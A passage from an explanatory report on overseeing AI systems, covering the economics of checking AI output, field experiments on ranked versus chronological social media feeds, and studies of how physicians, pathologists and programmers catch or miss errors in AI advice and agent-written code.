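The exact result depends on the assumed pattern of search, and no experiment on people supports it. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers. But the result gives a reason to make work easier to check as well as more accurate. It also suggests that trusting a system too much is worse than trusting it too little. If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, a worker who believes it errs a tenth as often as it does loses 33.5 minutes per task compared with a well-informed worker, counting the time others spend on the extra defects. A worker who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes.

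Checks also help the supervisor estimate the error rate p, which she needs to know to decide whether checking is worthwhile. If she stops checking, she won't notice when an update pushes the rate from 1% back to 5%. About 300 audited decisions without an error would make her 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, by a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies. This assumes that the audit finds every error. If it finds only 40% of them, she needs about 750 audited decisions with no errors found. A check that loses money on one decision can therefore be worth making for what it reveals about the next 10,000. The same reasoning supports *triage*, which means sorting cases so that people see only some of them.

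With AI agents, where the check happens also matters. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies a similar condition to a chain of agents that pass work to one another. Checking an agent's input can stop the errors it would inherit but not the new ones it makes, so if most errors are new, even a perfect check prevents few errors.

### Does the supervisor have to understand the system?

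People often supervise experts whose work they couldn't do or fully follow. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can ask how many of a surgeon's patients recovered, get a second opinion, and sue if the surgeon is negligent. A homeowner can refuse to pay the plumber until the leak stops.

An answer can also be easier to verify than to find. If you look for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 by trying each prime in turn, you will fail 23 times before reaching 89. Checking that 89 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. Lijo imagines an analyst who would need 90 minutes to write a one-page brief with figures from company filings, but only 34 minutes to compare an AI's draft with the filings and correct two wrong figures.

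In some ways AI systems are easier to supervise by results than people are. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on a thousand old scans with known answers and repeat the test after every update, but it can't ask a surgeon to repeat a thousand old operations. An organisation can also get a second AI's opinion at little cost, or use *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge.

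However, verification is not always so easy. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, contrasts copying fields out of documents, where checking takes much less work than producing the answer, with work that rests on judgement, where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. The effort also depends on what the system reports. A program that finds an unfair clause in a contract can highlight it, but if it reports that there is none, the lawyer may have to read the whole contract to be sure.

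A supervisor can't use results until they arrive, and some take a long time. A bank may need years to learn whether it lent to the right people, and by then it may have replaced the software several times, so the record would describe a system that nobody uses any more.

Other results never arrive. If the software rejects a good borrower, the bank never learns that she would have repaid the loan. The bank could find out how often this happens by lending to one in fifty rejected applicants, chosen at random, but it would have to accept more bad debts. In many fields such an experiment would be unacceptable. A hospital can't randomly withhold a treatment to test whether a tool was right to recommend it.

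Some results are visible only to an expert. The AI-written change that would have damaged how people view their mail did fix the bug it was meant to fix, so a manager who checked only the bug would have called it a success. A patient who recovers may not know that a better treatment would have spared her a year of pain.

Incentives and second opinions have limits too. An AI system has no licence or savings to lose, as a surgeon does, so the incentive has to work on the company that makes or uses it. Two AI systems that learned from similar data may agree because they make the same mistake. Good results are also weak evidence of how a system will perform in new conditions, unless somebody knows what produced them. The wolf detector had a perfect record, and only a person who looked into how it worked, or tested it on a husky in the snow, would have known not to rely on it in winter.

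A supervisor doesn't always have to follow the system's reasoning, but she has to know what a bad result would look like, when it would appear, and what she could still do about it. *Don't blame me* suggests that limited understanding may matter less when oversight is mainly meant to improve performance than when it has to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. This is plausible because an organisation can measure average performance afterwards, but someone has to recognise a particular wrong in time to prevent it.

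Supervision by results is therefore most promising where errors show quickly and people can undo them. Elsewhere, someone has to understand the system well enough to recognise an error before it does damage. Bainbridge thought that processes that can fail within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond, needed a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

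## Field experiments on ranked social media feeds

A social media feed does the same job as the filter in Simon's office. People follow more accounts than they can read, so software decides which posts come first, and many users never reach the rest. Researchers can test both Simon's argument about attention and Harari's claim about power by randomly assigning people different feeds.

### How a ranked feed works

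A *chronological feed* shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In a *ranked feed*, the software gathers candidate posts and predicts, for each one, the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each chance by a weight the company has set, adds up the results for each post, and shows the posts with the highest totals first.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. Post A is a photo of a friend's new kitchen. The user has a 10% chance of liking it and a 0.5% chance of replying. Post B insults the party she votes for. She has a 3% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of replying.

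Post A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.15

Post B: 0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.23

Post B comes first, although she is more than three times as likely to like post A. If the company cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 4, post A would come first, with a score of 0.12 to post B's 0.11. The company can therefore change what people see first without removing a post or learning anything new about its users.

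Weights can also be negative. The blog helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, mentions two weights from Twitter's 2023 system, about −369 if the user reports the post and +75 if she replies and the post's author responds. With those weights, a 1% chance of a report cancels nearly a 5% chance of such a reply.

In January 2026, Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), promised to publish the code of its new ranking system and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation, *X algorithm*, by Musk's company xAI, describes a "For You" feed that combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere on the platform. A single model based on xAI's language model Grok predicts the chance of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's score is a weighted sum of these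 predictions. xAI reports that it has removed all of the hand-designed features, hundreds of which were used in the 2023 system.

Outsiders can therefore learn the general method from the code, but not why one post scored higher than another, because that depends on what the model learned from users' past behaviour. The older formula was a little easier to interpret. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on clicks such as "not interested in this tweet", because people could improve their feeds by spending some time marking what they didn't want. But researchers have to collect people's feeds to find out how a ranking system changes them.

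### What people see, and what they say they want

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares the ranked and chronological feeds that real Twitter users would each get at the same moment, looking at the visibility of political accounts. Exposure was much more concentrated on a few accounts in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, largely because the ranked feed showed people far more of Musk's posts.

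Ranking also hides a great deal. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, which covers posts from early 2023, estimates that Twitter's ranking reduced the visibility of posts with no likes by 88%. Part of this may be circular, because the auditors counted the likes weeks later, and a post that few people are shown has little chance to earn any.

Without ranking, people might spread their attention more evenly. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed, which has this effect but lowers engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, though it raises engagement in about a third of the months modelled. The simulated users can only see accounts they have already retweeted, so the model leaves out one of the main functions of a ranked feed, introducing people to strangers.

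Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested a possible defense of ranking, that it concentrates attention on the posts people like best. Their study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, involved 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each user's ranked feed, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in a random order and said whether they wanted to see similar posts.

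The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

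Overall, users liked the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political posts in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks their feed. Extra time is therefore poor evidence that people want the political posts they get.

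What people say they want may not be a better guide than what they do. Someone may tell a researcher that she wants calm, informative posts and still enjoy reading arguments. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made of the ten posts that each user said she valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common in both feeds. The simulation had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

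### Whether the order changes opinions

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading each post, which can't show whether the feeling lasts. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a much longer test, run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Some consenting users got a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the normal ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

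People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers found no significant change in how much people knew about politics, how extreme their views on issues were, or how much they disliked the other party. (Researchers call this dislike *affective polarisation*.)

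Other experiments in the same project had similar results. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* lists one that showed people less content from politically like-minded sources and one that removed reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* points out that the findings supported neither Meta's harshest critics nor the lawmakers who wanted to make feeds chronological.

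Bagchi and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) objected that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. People who kept the ranked feed therefore saw less misinformation than they normally would have. This seriously weakens the conclusion that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from untrustworthy news, but the randomized comparison still shows what the two feeds did during those months. The objection matters less for the finding about attitudes, although a ranked feed with unusually little misinformation may also have had a smaller effect to detect.

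Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign and moved only the posts in their feeds that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

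Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and sent the posts to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged it if it had at least four. Before the intervention, flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts to people's feeds, which raised their exposure by 23%.

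Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. These shifts are small on a 100-degree scale, but Piccardi and colleagues compare each to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large as the estimate.

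Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions when they surveyed participants afterwards. Neither treatment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reshared posts. About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but it also means that somebody can slightly change people's feelings by reordering their feeds, without their noticing.

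### Switching the ranking on and off

All these participants were already used to a ranked feed or had a feed that the researchers modified. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also covers people who had been avoiding the ranking. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About three quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching in either direction.

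When people switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, their opinions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle to the point where about 55% of people are less conservative than she is. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

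Switching the ranking *off* changed the same measure of opinion by only an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result. Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

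Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises because ranking changes whom people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one, while posts by political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The ranked feed also had a somewhat larger share of conservative posts. Among people who switched to it, 11.7% followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not.

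A user who follows an activist keeps seeing the activist's posts after turning the ranking off. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. But only a minority of participants supplied feeds for this comparison.

Another possible explanation is that people who had actively chosen a chronological feed react more strongly to a ranked one. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got the same result, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. A better test would randomly assign new users to one of the two feeds on the day they join, and later switch half of each group to the other.

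The direction of the effect may also be specific to X. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites research in which Twitter's ranking already amplified right-leaning political content before Musk's takeover, so the direction may not be due to Musk, who endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in opinion, while Democrats' opinions barely changed. A ranking system that promoted persuasive posts from both sides might affect many people without changing the average opinion.

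### Why the results differ

A feed shifts people's attention easily because they can read whatever is at the top without changing their minds. Their opinions also depend on their family, friends, job, television and past. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, cutting exposure to the hostile posts by 91% warmed people's feelings by about two degrees. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on particular events may move sooner than party loyalty. Someone who has voted for the same party for thirty years may have no settled view on an investigation she has just heard about.

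The experiments also compare different things. Guess and colleagues mostly measured what happens when people leave a ranked feed. If ranking influences people early, by leading them to accounts they keep following, removing it years later will show little effect even if the original effect was large. The Facebook and Instagram result is therefore consistent with the X result, though this doesn't prove that Facebook's ranking ever had a political effect.

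Researchers who work with a platform can study many more people and get accurate records of what those people did, but the platform can change its ranking during the study, as Meta did. Independent researchers don't need the company's permission, but they have less control. Gauthier and colleagues had to ask most participants whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. Piccardi and colleagues could only rearrange posts that X had already chosen, or add hostile posts from other participants' feeds, and only when people used X in a web browser. Ranking changes can also affect independent studies, because a company can alter its software at any time without telling anyone.

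None of these experiments shows what would happen if everyone's feed changed. When a few thousand people get a chronological feed, politicians and journalists still write for the ranked one. If angry posts stopped attracting readers, people might write fewer of them, and even the chronological feed would become calmer. An experiment that randomly assigns individuals misses this effect, which could be larger than those researchers have measured.

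Together, the results support Simon much more clearly than Harari. Whoever ranks a feed can greatly change what people see. The effects on beliefs are small or undetectable over a few weeks or months. But small effects could matter to a company with tens of millions of users, particularly if they accumulate or an election is close.

### AI summaries as selectors

A user who doubts a ranked feed can keep scrolling, or switch to a chronological one if the platform offers it. AI summaries of search results filter more heavily. The system picks the sources and rewrites a little from each into a single answer, so the reader may never see any of the originals.

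The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

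Pew didn't randomly decide who saw a summary. Google produced summaries more often for long searches and for questions, and someone who asks when a shop closes may not need a link anyway. The summaries may therefore have caused only part of the difference. Google rejected the study, calling its method flawed and its searches unrepresentative. A stronger test would hide the summaries from randomly chosen users who make the same kinds of searches.

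People may be no worse off for clicking less, since a correct summary saves them time, as Simon wanted. But they will rarely discover when a summary is wrong. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error, and people open links equally often whether the summary is right or wrong. Out of 10,000 summaries, 200 would be wrong, and people would open a link for at most 18 of them. Even then, the page they open might not mention the point the summary got wrong.

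Pew measured clicks, which are a form of attention, and the feed experiments show that changing what people pay attention to doesn't necessarily change their beliefs. A summary might have more influence than a feed because it directly answers a question the person has just asked. It might also have less, because many searches are about things like opening hours, which people don't have strong opinions about.

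### The option of a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people avoid personalised ranking on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires these services to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several versions to let users switch between them easily, in the same part of the site or app where the ranking appears.

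The option could be a chronological feed, but a list of the most popular posts in the country could also qualify, since it would be the same for everyone. Such a list would still direct attention, and might concentrate it more than a personalised feed does.

A right to switch feeds does little for people who never use it. The best indication here of how many people would use it comes from the United States, where 24% of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were using X's chronological feed before it began, although the ranked feed was the default. But the participants were all active users who had volunteered for a survey panel, and Europeans on other platforms may behave differently.

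Companies can also make it inconvenient to choose a feed without profiling. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep such a feed once they had chosen it. Until then, the apps had kept returning them to the personalised feed. People who have to choose again every time they open an app will probably give up eventually.

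Even people who stay with an alternative to the ranked feed may not get what they hoped for. The chronological feed that Guess and colleagues tested contained more untrustworthy content than the ranked one. Someone who turns off profiling after ten years also still follows the accounts she found through it, unless she removes them herself.

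## Experiments on people checking AI advice and AI work

A supervisor who has picked the right case to check can still judge it wrongly. Researchers study this by giving people questions with known answers, showing them an AI's answer to each, and recording whether they change their minds.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly on her own. An AI correctly diagnoses 65 of those 70 and 25 of the 30 she got wrong, for a total of 90. If she switches to the AI's answer whenever they disagree, she gains 25 correct diagnoses and loses 5, which also gives her 90. She would get the same total if she accepted only 20 of the 25 useful corrections but kept her own answer in all five cases where she was right and the AI was wrong. Her accuracy is the same either way, but she catches none of the AI's mistakes if she always switches.

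Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two measures that tell these habits apart:

Adoption of correct advice = cases where the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Resistance to wrong advice = cases where the person kept a correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

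The technical names for adoption and resistance are *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. A doctor who always switches scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance. The choosier doctor in the example scores 80% and 100%. Appropriate reliance means scoring close to 100% on both.

Poor resistance to wrong AI advice becomes harder to detect from average accuracy as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 99 of 100 cases, a doctor who gives up every correct answer that differs from the AI's loses at most one correct answer. Resistance also becomes harder to measure directly, because a trial of thousands of decisions may include only a few dozen in which the person was right and the AI was wrong.

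### Whether people and AI do better together

Many experiments only compare people using an AI with people working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) also compares the human-AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

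According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the review, the human-AI pair gained 0.46 standard deviations where the people were better than the AI at the task and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. This is probably because recognising bad advice often takes much the same knowledge as doing the task. Someone who knows more than the AI can use its good suggestions and drop the bad ones, while someone who knows less will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

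*Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions two other findings from the review that make the average look less discouraging. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, while pairs did better at creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

The AI systems in those experiments are now very old. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis and keeps adding new studies as they appear. AI agents find the papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the results, with minimal human involvement. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the human-AI pairs again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The problem still appears when newer studies are included, although the agents may have misread some papers without anybody noticing.

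*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone in the studies that tested both.

This comparison can understate the value of human oversight, because an average counts every error equally. Suppose a supervisor wrongly overrules the AI ten times, each time ordering an unnecessary second scan, and once stops it from sending a dying patient home. Her interventions lower average accuracy, but she is well worth having because the error she prevents is much more serious than the ten she introduces.

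### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues studied how doctors use an AI's advice when the AI shows its sources. Their assistant, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, picks an answer to a multiple-choice question, and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their original answer.

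Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 did better with CORA and one did worse. Judged by the averages, the tool looks like a clear success.

The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). In the other 17 of those 48 cases, about a third, a physician gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong. The physicians lost 23 correct answers in all, so the remaining six must have been on questions where CORA was right.

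Chanda and colleagues then divided the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer. Physicians adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time when they saw support and 34.0% of the time when they didn't. They resisted wrong advice 92.0% of the time when they saw no support, but only 34.8% of the time when they did, abandoning their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

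The resistance figures come from only 23 decisions with apparent support and 25 without. Their 95% confidence intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

A more serious problem is that the study did not randomly assign the support. The physicians judged it themselves after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read the passage more generously, so her doubt could explain both the rating and the switch. To separate the effect of support from that of doubt, Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, merely concern the same topic, or contradict it, and with no passage at all.

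Paying attention to citations was reasonable, because they did carry information. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support in the citations and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage about the right disease and the right drug can look like support without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

The physicians also lost more correct answers by doubting CORA than by trusting it. In 61 cases, they rejected its correct advice and were wrong. If they had always followed it, they would have gained those 61 answers and kept six others that they lost on questions where CORA was right. They would also have lost 31 correct answers, for a net gain of 36. Always following the AI would have raised average accuracy but removed the human check. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much worse the 31 new errors are than the 67 old ones.

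The physicians answered exam questions, with no patients involved. They also considered each question twice, so some of the corrections may have come from thinking again and not from CORA. A comparison group that reconsidered its answers without help, or with only a textbook, would show how many did.

### Two other medical trials

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case and listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with theirs. Some saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, while others answered first. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for answers that relied only on conventional resources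 such as medical websites. The AI alone averaged 87% in the main analysis, not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

The 75% is the average score of the first answers from physicians who then consulted the AI, so the trial had no separate group that worked without it throughout. Comparing the physicians' answers before and after they consulted it still shows some harm. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which a doctor would act on, scores improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12 (about 8%). Because physicians could earn partial credit, these figures don't show exactly how often they adopted or resisted the AI's advice, but there were again cases, hidden by a good average, in which the doctor did worse after consulting the AI.

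Harm from AI advice looks far rarer in the trial that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases from slides, once with an AI's prediction and once without, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The less experienced pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and the more experienced ones 4.4. In 12 of the pairs (0.2%), a pathologist who had been right alone adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

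The comparable figure for CORA is 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%, which is ten times as high. But CORA was also wrong more often, in 92 of those decisions, while the pathologists' AI was wrong in 120 readings out of a much larger total. When the AI was wrong, the pathologists made this kind of error 10% of the time and CORA's users 18%, so most of the difference comes from how often each AI was wrong.

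When the AI was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis was right in 26 of 120 readings. They resisted wrong advice in at most 26 of 38 cases (68%), assuming they had been right without the AI in all 26. That is close to the 65% in CORA's trial. The pathologists seem to have avoided harm mostly because the AI was rarely wrong, and they might do worse in a hospital where it made more mistakes.

In 93 of the 120 readings, the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, and in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Guo and colleagues reasonably don't count these 81 as harm from the AI. They are still failures of oversight, since a person who would have made the same mistake as the AI is unlikely to catch it.

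Pathologists also ignored a lot of correct advice. The AI was right in 97.7% of readings, so the pathologists must have given a wrong diagnosis more than 300 times while the correct one was on the screen. The trial can't separate the AI's influence on any one case from normal inconsistency, because a pathologist who looks at the same slide a month later won't always give the same diagnosis.

People can be much worse at resisting wrong advice when they have learned to trust a system that then makes frequent mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Very experienced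 radiologists rated 45.5% and 82.3% correctly.

### Supervising a coding agent

In the medical trials, people had an answer to accept or reject, but someone supervising an agent usually has to work out what could be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to use a coding agent for six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that the check did not catch. The instructions warned that code could pass the check without meeting every requirement.

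Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements as 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager would have learned little by asking how sure they were.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund, however, would see that the total wasn't zero.

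In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done more than the automatic check. In 23 cases they only did something generic, like rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work, and in five they tested for a plausible but unrelated problem. In another five, their test exposed the defect but they didn't realise what the result meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The main problem was that people often didn't know what to check, so telling them to check more wouldn't address it.

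People also took longer on tasks where they caught a silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, against 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes presumably went on repairing the defect rather than checking for it. Those who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keyboard activity may therefore be a poor measure of how well someone supervises.

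Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Still, the results suggest that using agents a lot doesn't teach people to supervise them, and that an organisation needs supervisors who can do the underlying work.

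Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between. This is the most striking result but also one of the weakest, because the 11 cases came from only six people, and three more fixes would have raised the rate to 36%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this. Overall, people were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). Testing whether a failure makes people careful and a single success makes them careless again would require a much larger experiment that varies the number of correct tasks in between.

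People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after learning how their first three solutions had done. One participant began to suspect a trap after seeing these results. Everyone got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The laboratory setting may have made participants more or less careful than they would be at work. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a reliable agent. But missing a defect had no bad consequences, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

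### Explanations, warnings and answering first

Of three common remedies, showing people the AI's uncertainty has the best recent evidence. Making people answer before they see the AI's advice has mixed results, and explanations can make people agree with the AI even when it is wrong.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise earlier work on explanations. Jabbour and others (2023) found that advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and others (2023) found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

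Explanations can help a supervisor if wrong answers usually come with visibly bad ones. The citations in CORA's trial seem to have helped in this way, since physicians resisted nearly all the wrong answers whose citations looked weak. They were little help when a wrong answer came with a convincing passage. Chanda and colleagues suggest designs that show whether a source proves an answer or merely concerns the same subject. We can't tell from their trial how much time the citations added, because every physician saw them, but the planned session of 20 to 30 minutes allowed less than two minutes for each question.

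*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested warnings about the accuracy of AI advice. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Physicians in this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

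The case ratings were averages from three AI models of different families, so the traffic light was partly a second opinion. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green light might mislead a physician as badly as a convincing citation. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. With an AI that errs 2% of the time, nearly every light would be green, and people might stop looking at it. The trial's abstract gives no figure for the extra time physicians needed, though a coloured light takes only a moment to read.

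Having people answer before they see an AI's advice is meant to make them think without its influence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs with this aim, known as *cognitive forcing*. They reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs worst.

The physicians in Everett's trial gained no clear benefit from answering before they saw the AI's opinion. Those who saw the opinion first scored three percentage points higher overall, though that difference could be due to chance. They also scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is probably not due to chance. Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's opinion first. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to a statistically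 significant 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

This doesn't show that answering first fails as a safeguard. Everett and colleagues compared average scores and did not deliberately include wrong advice, so physicians who answered first could have been better at resisting the AI's errors without scoring higher. The trial was also designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points and could easily miss a smaller one.

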